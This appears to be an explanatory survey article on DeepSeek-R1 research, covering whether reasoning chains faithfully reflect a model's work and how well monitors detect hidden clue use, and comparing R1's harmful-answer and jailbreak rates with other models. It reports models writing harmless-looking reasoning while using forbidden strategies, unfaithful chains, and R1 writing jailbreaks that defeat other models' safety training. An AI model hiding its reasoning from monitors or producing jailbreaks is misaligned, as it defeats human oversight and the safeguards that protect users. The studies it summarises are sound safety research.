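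METR challenged the two later steps of the argument, the claims that an overseer cannot detect an omitted influence and that harmful behaviour resembles a simple hint. Its researchers tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3, but not R1. They replaced multiple-choice questions with hard mathematics problems whose answers are whole numbers, which makes guessing impractical. They wrote 131 clues, ranging from a plain statement of the answer to small puzzles hidden in emails or code. Some were too hard for a model to decode without writing out its reasoning.

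In 21,272 runs with complex clues, METR found only three where the chain plausibly neither mentioned the clue nor showed the main steps of working it out. This standard is looser than Anthropic's, which required the chain to acknowledge the clue. By Anthropic's standard, METR also found many unfaithful chains, even with complex clues.

METR then gave another model, OpenAI's o3, the problem, the chain and the answer, but not the clue, and had it judge whether the first model had used one. It correctly identified 99.3% of the runs in which the model used a clue and 96.2% of those in which it did not. It did almost as well with simple clues that the chain never mentioned, apparently because a chain that reaches the answer to a hard problem without solving it looks suspicious.

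This is strong evidence that an unfaithful chain can still be monitorable, but the test made detection easier. The prompts strongly encouraged the models to use the clues, which could leave unusual traces. The runs without clues also used easier problems, so the judge may have been responding partly to difficulty. A false-alarm rate of 3.8% also matters when misbehaviour is rare. If 10 runs in 10,000 involved a forbidden shortcut, such a judge would catch nearly all of them but also flag about 380 runs that didn't.

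METR accepts that simple behaviour may leave no trace in a chain of thought, such as when a model considers protected characteristics while reviewing a CV. Cornish and Rogers raise the same worry about CV screening. The two papers agree about influences that need no written reasoning, even though they seem opposed. METR's optimism concerns behaviour that takes planning, such as sabotage that a model must work out in steps.

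Discussion on LessWrong divided along similar lines. One commenter on *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* thought the paper did not greatly reduce the safety value of reading chains of thought, because its hints required so little hidden reasoning. The commenter argued that a plan to deceive overseers would take more steps and would be more likely to appear in the text. *AI CoT Reasoning Is Often Unfaithful*, a post on the same site, instead stressed that the models were unfaithful most of the time. The Anthropic researchers took a middle position, writing in their Alignment Forum summary that monitoring was unlikely to catch rare, catastrophic behaviour reliably in settings like theirs, but might still reveal problems during training and evaluation.

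### Human words for machine text

Part of the dispute is about vocabulary. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* says in a footnote that its word "thought" does not assume any likeness to human thoughts. It uses "rumination" in the agricultural sense, of a cow chewing its cud again. Most readers will probably think first of a person brooding, and a footnote does little to prevent that.

Cornish and Rogers object to human-like language in the model's own output. People say "Hmm" or "Wait, no" to signal hesitation or to hold their place in a conversation. A program that generates text one token at a time doesn't need to do either, so Cornish and Rogers regard these words as imitation of a human style. They fear the style will lead people to overestimate the system, as users of the simple chatbot ELIZA did in the 1960s.

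The experiments support this only in part. Wang and colleagues blocked such words in one large model with little effect on its accuracy, which suggests that the words are mostly decorative. But when Yang and colleagues inserted a wrong solution, adding "But wait, let me think again" after it raised accuracy, though at best to about half its normal level. The phrase can therefore change what the model writes next, whether or not it reflects anything like human doubt.

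"Thoughtology" also compared R1 with people, using sentences that human readers find hard. One type invites a misreading. In "While the secretary typed the memo neared completion", "the memo" at first seems to be what the secretary typed. Across 114 pairs of sentences, R1 usually wrote 200 to 300 more tokens for the misleading version than for a plain one. It also wrote more about the items that people more often got wrong, with correlations of −0.54 and −0.60 between the length of its reasoning chain and human accuracy.

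Another type of sentence sounds fine but makes no sense on reflection, such as "More girls graduated from high school last year than John did." These sentences lengthened R1's reasoning chains by more than 1,000 tokens on average. In both cases, R1 reasons longer about sentences that people find harder, even though nobody trained it specifically to parse sentences.

The content of the chains looks much less human than their length. Ordinary sentences used for comparison often drew about 1,000 tokens of reasoning, and a second cluster of chains ran to about 3,000. R1 debated at length whether a verb was transitive, a question that English speakers settle without grammatical terms. "DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology" concludes that the similarity in length does not justify a deeper comparison with human thought.

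### When the reasoning is not in the text

Monitoring works only if the model writes out the relevant reasoning in readable form, which R1 does not always do. "Thoughtology" found that R1 generally wrote chains of 500 to 700 tokens when asked about cultural values in English, but often wrote no chain when asked in Chinese.

A model can also compute while writing meaningless text. Barez and colleagues describe experiments in which filler, such as dots, helped specially trained models solve problems they had previously failed. Training can make the text misleading, too. In other work they cite, developers set a model's rewards using a monitor that read its chain of thought, and the model learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while it kept using the forbidden strategy.

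METR limits its conclusion because future models may be able to do complex tasks without a written chain of thought, developers may adopt designs that do not use one, or further training may remove natural language from the chain. Any of these changes would remove the feature that made METR's complex clues detectable.

By 2026, researchers had not settled whether a model's chains of thought reflect the work it actually does. The Canadian AI institute Amii raised this question that July in an explainer, *Unreliable narrators*, which described the chains as reasonable accounts of how one might think through a problem, like those a tutor would give.

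## Harmful answers and jailbreak risk

The abstract of *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* reports two safety findings in one sentence, but they come from separate experiments. In the first, R1 answered harmful requests more often than V3 did. In the second, R1 wrote jailbreaks that worked on other models. Jailbreaks are inputs that get a model to answer requests its safety training should make it refuse. Either finding could hold without the other, since a model that refuses every harmful request might still write effective jailbreaks.

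### Answers to direct requests

"Thoughtology" tested each of four models on 200 requests from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. Llama-Guard, a classifier that labels text as safe or harmful, labeled 30.0% of R1's responses and 18.0% of V3's as harmful. The rates were lower for two much smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B (13.5%) and Gemma-2-9B (0.5%).

The study reports percentages for each of six categories. They imply the following numbers:

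| Category | Requests | R1 harmful | V3 harmful | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons, drugs | 28 | 13 | 1 | 12 |
| Illegal activity | 58 | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| Cybercrime | 40 | 17 | 14 | 3 |
| Misinformation | 34 | 20 | 17 | 3 |
| General harm | 21 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Harassment | 19 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 200 | 60 | 36 | 24 |

Half of R1's 24 extra harmful responses therefore come from the chemical and biological category, which has only 28 requests. Treating the two models' responses as independent samples gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4 to 20 percentage points for the overall gap, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Without the chemical and biological requests, the gap shrinks to 7 points and its interval includes zero. The 13-to-1 split in that category is too uneven to dismiss as luck, but 28 requests on related subjects aren't enough to estimate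 how large the difference would be on a wider set.

The counts also depend on a single automatic judge, Llama-Guard, which may flag answers that wouldn't help anyone cause harm or miss ones that would. R1 and V3 write differently enough that its error rates might differ between them. A human check of the responses would have made the comparison more reliable.

### Other comparisons of R1 and V3

About two months before the preprint, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared R1 and V3 on larger sets of prompts in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, with GPT-4o as the judge. One set, AirBench, has 5,694 prompts based on government regulations and company policies. DeepSeek published its own safety results in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its *Nature* paper on the model. DeepSeek tested the models with and without the filter on its official service, which uses a model to check each question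 and answer against written safety standards.

The *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025), by a team at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Peking University, cites "Thoughtology" as evidence that open-weight reasoning models can be more vulnerable than earlier models. The team wrote 120 new requests in the same six HarmBench categories, along with 96 jailbreak prompts, and tested them on updated versions of R1 and V3.

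| Test | R1 unsafe | V3 unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| "Thoughtology", HarmBench | 30.0% | 18.0% |
| Zhou and colleagues, AirBench | 48.4% | 61.2% |
| Zhou and colleagues, cyberattack requests | 92.6% | 85.4% |
| Zhou and colleagues, code execution | 50.4% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek, models alone | over 20% | about 15% |
| DeepSeek, with filter | about 10% | about 5% |
| FlagEval, direct requests | 30.0% | 30.8% |
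| FlagEval, jailbreak prompts | 39.6% | 66.7% |

Which model is safer depends on the test. R1 did worse on cybersecurity tasks and in DeepSeek's own evaluation, but better on AirBench, the largest set. On FlagEval's direct requests, the two models differed by one request in 120. In the chemical and biological category, which produced half of the gap in "Thoughtology", R1 scored 40% and V3 45%. The FlagEval team used different prompts and newer models, so this doesn't refute the earlier result, but it does show that the gap between the two model families is not stable.

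Counting unsafe answers also doesn't show how helpful each one is. Zhou and colleagues compared cases where both R1 and V3 had answered unsafely, and automatic scoring models rated R1's answers as more helpful. In simulated phishing, both models attacked in every conversation, but R1 scored 2.89 out of 5 for social engineering skills, compared with 2.17 for V3. A more capable model can therefore do more harm even if it refuses just as often.

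Surveys have made little specific use of the HarmBench result. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) lists the study in its references, alongside Zhou and colleagues' paper. Hu and colleagues leave the study out of their discussion of safety and conclude from other papers that reasoning models are not safer than their base models.

### Does reasoning training weaken safety?

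Even a reliable gap between R1 and V3 would not show that learning to reason made R1 less safe, because DeepSeek gave each model its own later training. R1's final version started from their shared base, not from the finished V3, so it did not simply inherit V3's learned refusals. "Thoughtology" calls R1's harmful answers unsurprising because the model "has not undergone extensive safety training". Its safety section says only that the gap raises questions about reasoning training, a weaker claim than many readers might take from the abstract.

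A better test would measure the safety of a finished model that already refuses harmful requests, before and after reasoning training. R1-70b comes close, because DeepSeek made it by training Llama 3.3 on R1's outputs. Zhou and colleagues found that it was less safe than Llama 3.3 on all four of their main tests. The rate of safe responses fell from 52.9% for Llama 3.3 to 46.0% for R1-70b on AirBench, and from 70.4% to 43.2% on code execution.

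Several other papers point the same way, though none is confirmed to cite the study:

- *Safety Tax* (2025), which came out before "Thoughtology", reports that reasoning training made models less safe. Further training on safety data restored their safety but reduced their reasoning ability, though for one 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model the loss with one safety dataset was only about 1%.
- *SafeMLRM* (2025) tested models that handle images as well as text. Attacks succeeded 59.52% of the time on the reasoning models and 28.22% on their base models. The increase was about 40 points for models built on Qwen2.5, but one reasoning model became slightly safer than its base.
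- *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) found that reasoning examples can weaken the safeguards of Qwen2.5 models even when the examples contain nothing harmful. Its control experiment could not isolate the cause, such as the examples' length or their mathematical content.

R1-70b and the models in the Qwen2.5 experiment learned by imitating written reasoning. Reinforcement learning may affect safety differently. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) reports that models can improve at reasoning without becoming less safe when training rewards answers that a program can check. R1 went through both kinds of training, so comparing it with V3 cannot separate their effects.

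Writing out a chain before answering is a different matter from having learned to do so. Some models let users turn reasoning on or off, which helps isolate the effect of the chain. FlagEval tested several of these, as well as pairs of closely related models:

| Model | Direct requests: reasoning off | Direct requests: on | Jailbreak prompts: off | Jailbreak prompts: on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 34.4% | 25.0% |
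| Qwen3-235B | 12.5% | 30.0% | 56.2% | 63.5% |
| Qwen3-235B, July 2025 pair | 10.0% | 9.2% | 12.5% | 17.7% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B pair | 10.0% | 5.8% | 28.1% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.3% | 32.5% | 75.0% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7.5% | 5.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The *FlagEval Findings Report* describes the overall effect of reasoning as mixed. The original Qwen3-235B gave more harmful answers with reasoning on, which fits the worry that "Thoughtology" raised. A few months later, the separate reasoning and non-reasoning versions of the same model scored nearly the same on direct requests. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning increased the risk from direct requests but reduced the risk from jailbreak prompts. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model, scored no higher than 2.5% on direct requests and 0% on jailbreak prompts. Reasoning and open weights therefore do not necessarily lead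 a model to answer harmful requests, although anyone who can download a model can also try to remove its safeguards.

### Jailbreaks written by R1

In its second experiment, "Thoughtology" used R1 to write jailbreaks and tested them on the same four models. Llama-Guard again judged the responses.

| Target | Attack success rate: direct requests | With R1's jailbreaks | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
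| R1 | 30.0% | 72.5% | 42.5 points |
| V3 | 18.0% | 66.0% | 48.0 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.5% | 76.0% | 62.5 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.5% | 73.0% | 72.5 points |

These differences are far too large to be due to sampling chance. They also show that a model's refusal rate on direct requests is a poor guide to its resistance to attack. Gemma refused almost all direct requests, but under attack it did slightly worse than R1 and clearly worse than V3. The authors suggest that R1's jailbreaks could deceive even advanced safety classifiers. If so, Llama-Guard, itself a safety classifier, may have missed some harmful answers.

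The authors attribute the attacks' success to R1's reasoning abilities, but the experiment does not test this because R1 was the only attacker. A test would require V3 or another non-reasoning model to write jailbreaks under the same conditions. Without that comparison, the result shows that R1 can write effective jailbreaks, but not that it writes better ones than a non-reasoning model of similar general ability. Researchers have since run automated attacks on much larger models, as in *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (2025).

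### How R1 and later models withstand attack

The best-known figure for R1's safety is probably Cisco's 100% jailbreak success rate, which is easy to confuse with the 30% in "Thoughtology". SecurityWeek reports that Cisco, a technology company, got this result by running an automatic jailbreaking program on 50 HarmBench prompts. Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's training methods, including reinforcement learning, may have compromised the model's safety. But in the same test, the program succeeded only 26% of the time against OpenAI's o1, which is also a reasoning model.

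The US government reached a similar result for a later version of R1. In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, while the American models answered 8%. Ticong (2025) notes in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that CAISI ran the downloaded models itself, so the filter on DeepSeek's official service did not affect the results.

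The gap is much too wide to be explained by the strong political framing of CAISI's announcement, which refers to "adversary AI". The gap is also weak evidence about the effects of reasoning, because the American group included reasoning models such as GPT-5 and gpt-oss. The evaluation compares developers and their safeguards and does not address whether R1 is less safe than V3.

Studies disagree on whether reasoning models resist attacks better than non-reasoning models. *Weakest Link in the Chain* (2025) found that attacks succeeded against reasoning models 42.51% of the time on average, compared with 45.53% for non-reasoning models. *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* cites a test in which R1 also did slightly better than its non-reasoning counterpart, at 34.94% compared with 39.14%. The paper suggests that studies finding reasoning harmful often use attacks designed for reasoning models, while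 those finding it helpful use general ones. This may explain part of the disagreement, but not the HarmBench gap in "Thoughtology", which came from direct requests without any attack.

DeepSeek's later models refuse more when asked directly. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every direct harmful request they tried, but that attacks on it succeeded 98% to 100% of the time. A test that used only direct requests, like the first "Thoughtology" experiment, would have given this model a perfect score.

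Some other Chinese open-weight models have become harder to jailbreak. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 malicious cybersecurity requests, even under public jailbreaks. It still answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, and it never refused practical tasks in developing software exploits.

### Using reasoning to improve refusals

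R1 seems to give most of its harmful answers even after its reasoning chain has identified the problem. An automatic analysis in the *FlagEval Findings Report* found that R1's chains identified possible controversy in every harmful request, yet 31.9% of its answers gave enough detail to be potentially harmful. Zhou and colleagues observed that R1 refuses when its chain addresses safety and concludes that the request is unsafe, and otherwise answers. If the chain has this much influence, training a model to reason better about safety should produce more refusals.

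Three papers from 2026 try this, and none is confirmed to cite "Thoughtology". *ThinkSafe* steers a model towards refusing harmful requests, collects the safety reasoning it writes, and trains it on that text. The method balanced safety and reasoning ability well in Qwen3 models and in smaller models trained on R1's outputs. Because the model learns from its own writing, it may avoid some of the loss of ability that *Safety Tax* describes.

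*Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) starts from the finding that models distinguish safe from unsafe content better in their final answers than in their reasoning chains. Training that rewards only a safe answer can leave unsafe reasoning in place, which matters when users can read it. The paper's method rewards safe reasoning as well as safe answers. In half of the training examples, it also begins the chain with reasoning that leads toward the wrong response, so that the model learns to recover.

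*SAVeR²* (2026) also rewards safe reasoning and reports significant safety gains for Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small reasoning model, on two sets of harmful requests. Responses grew slightly longer during training, which the paper interprets as more elaborate reasoning about safety. Length alone is weak evidence for that, since a reasoning chain can grow without adding anything useful.
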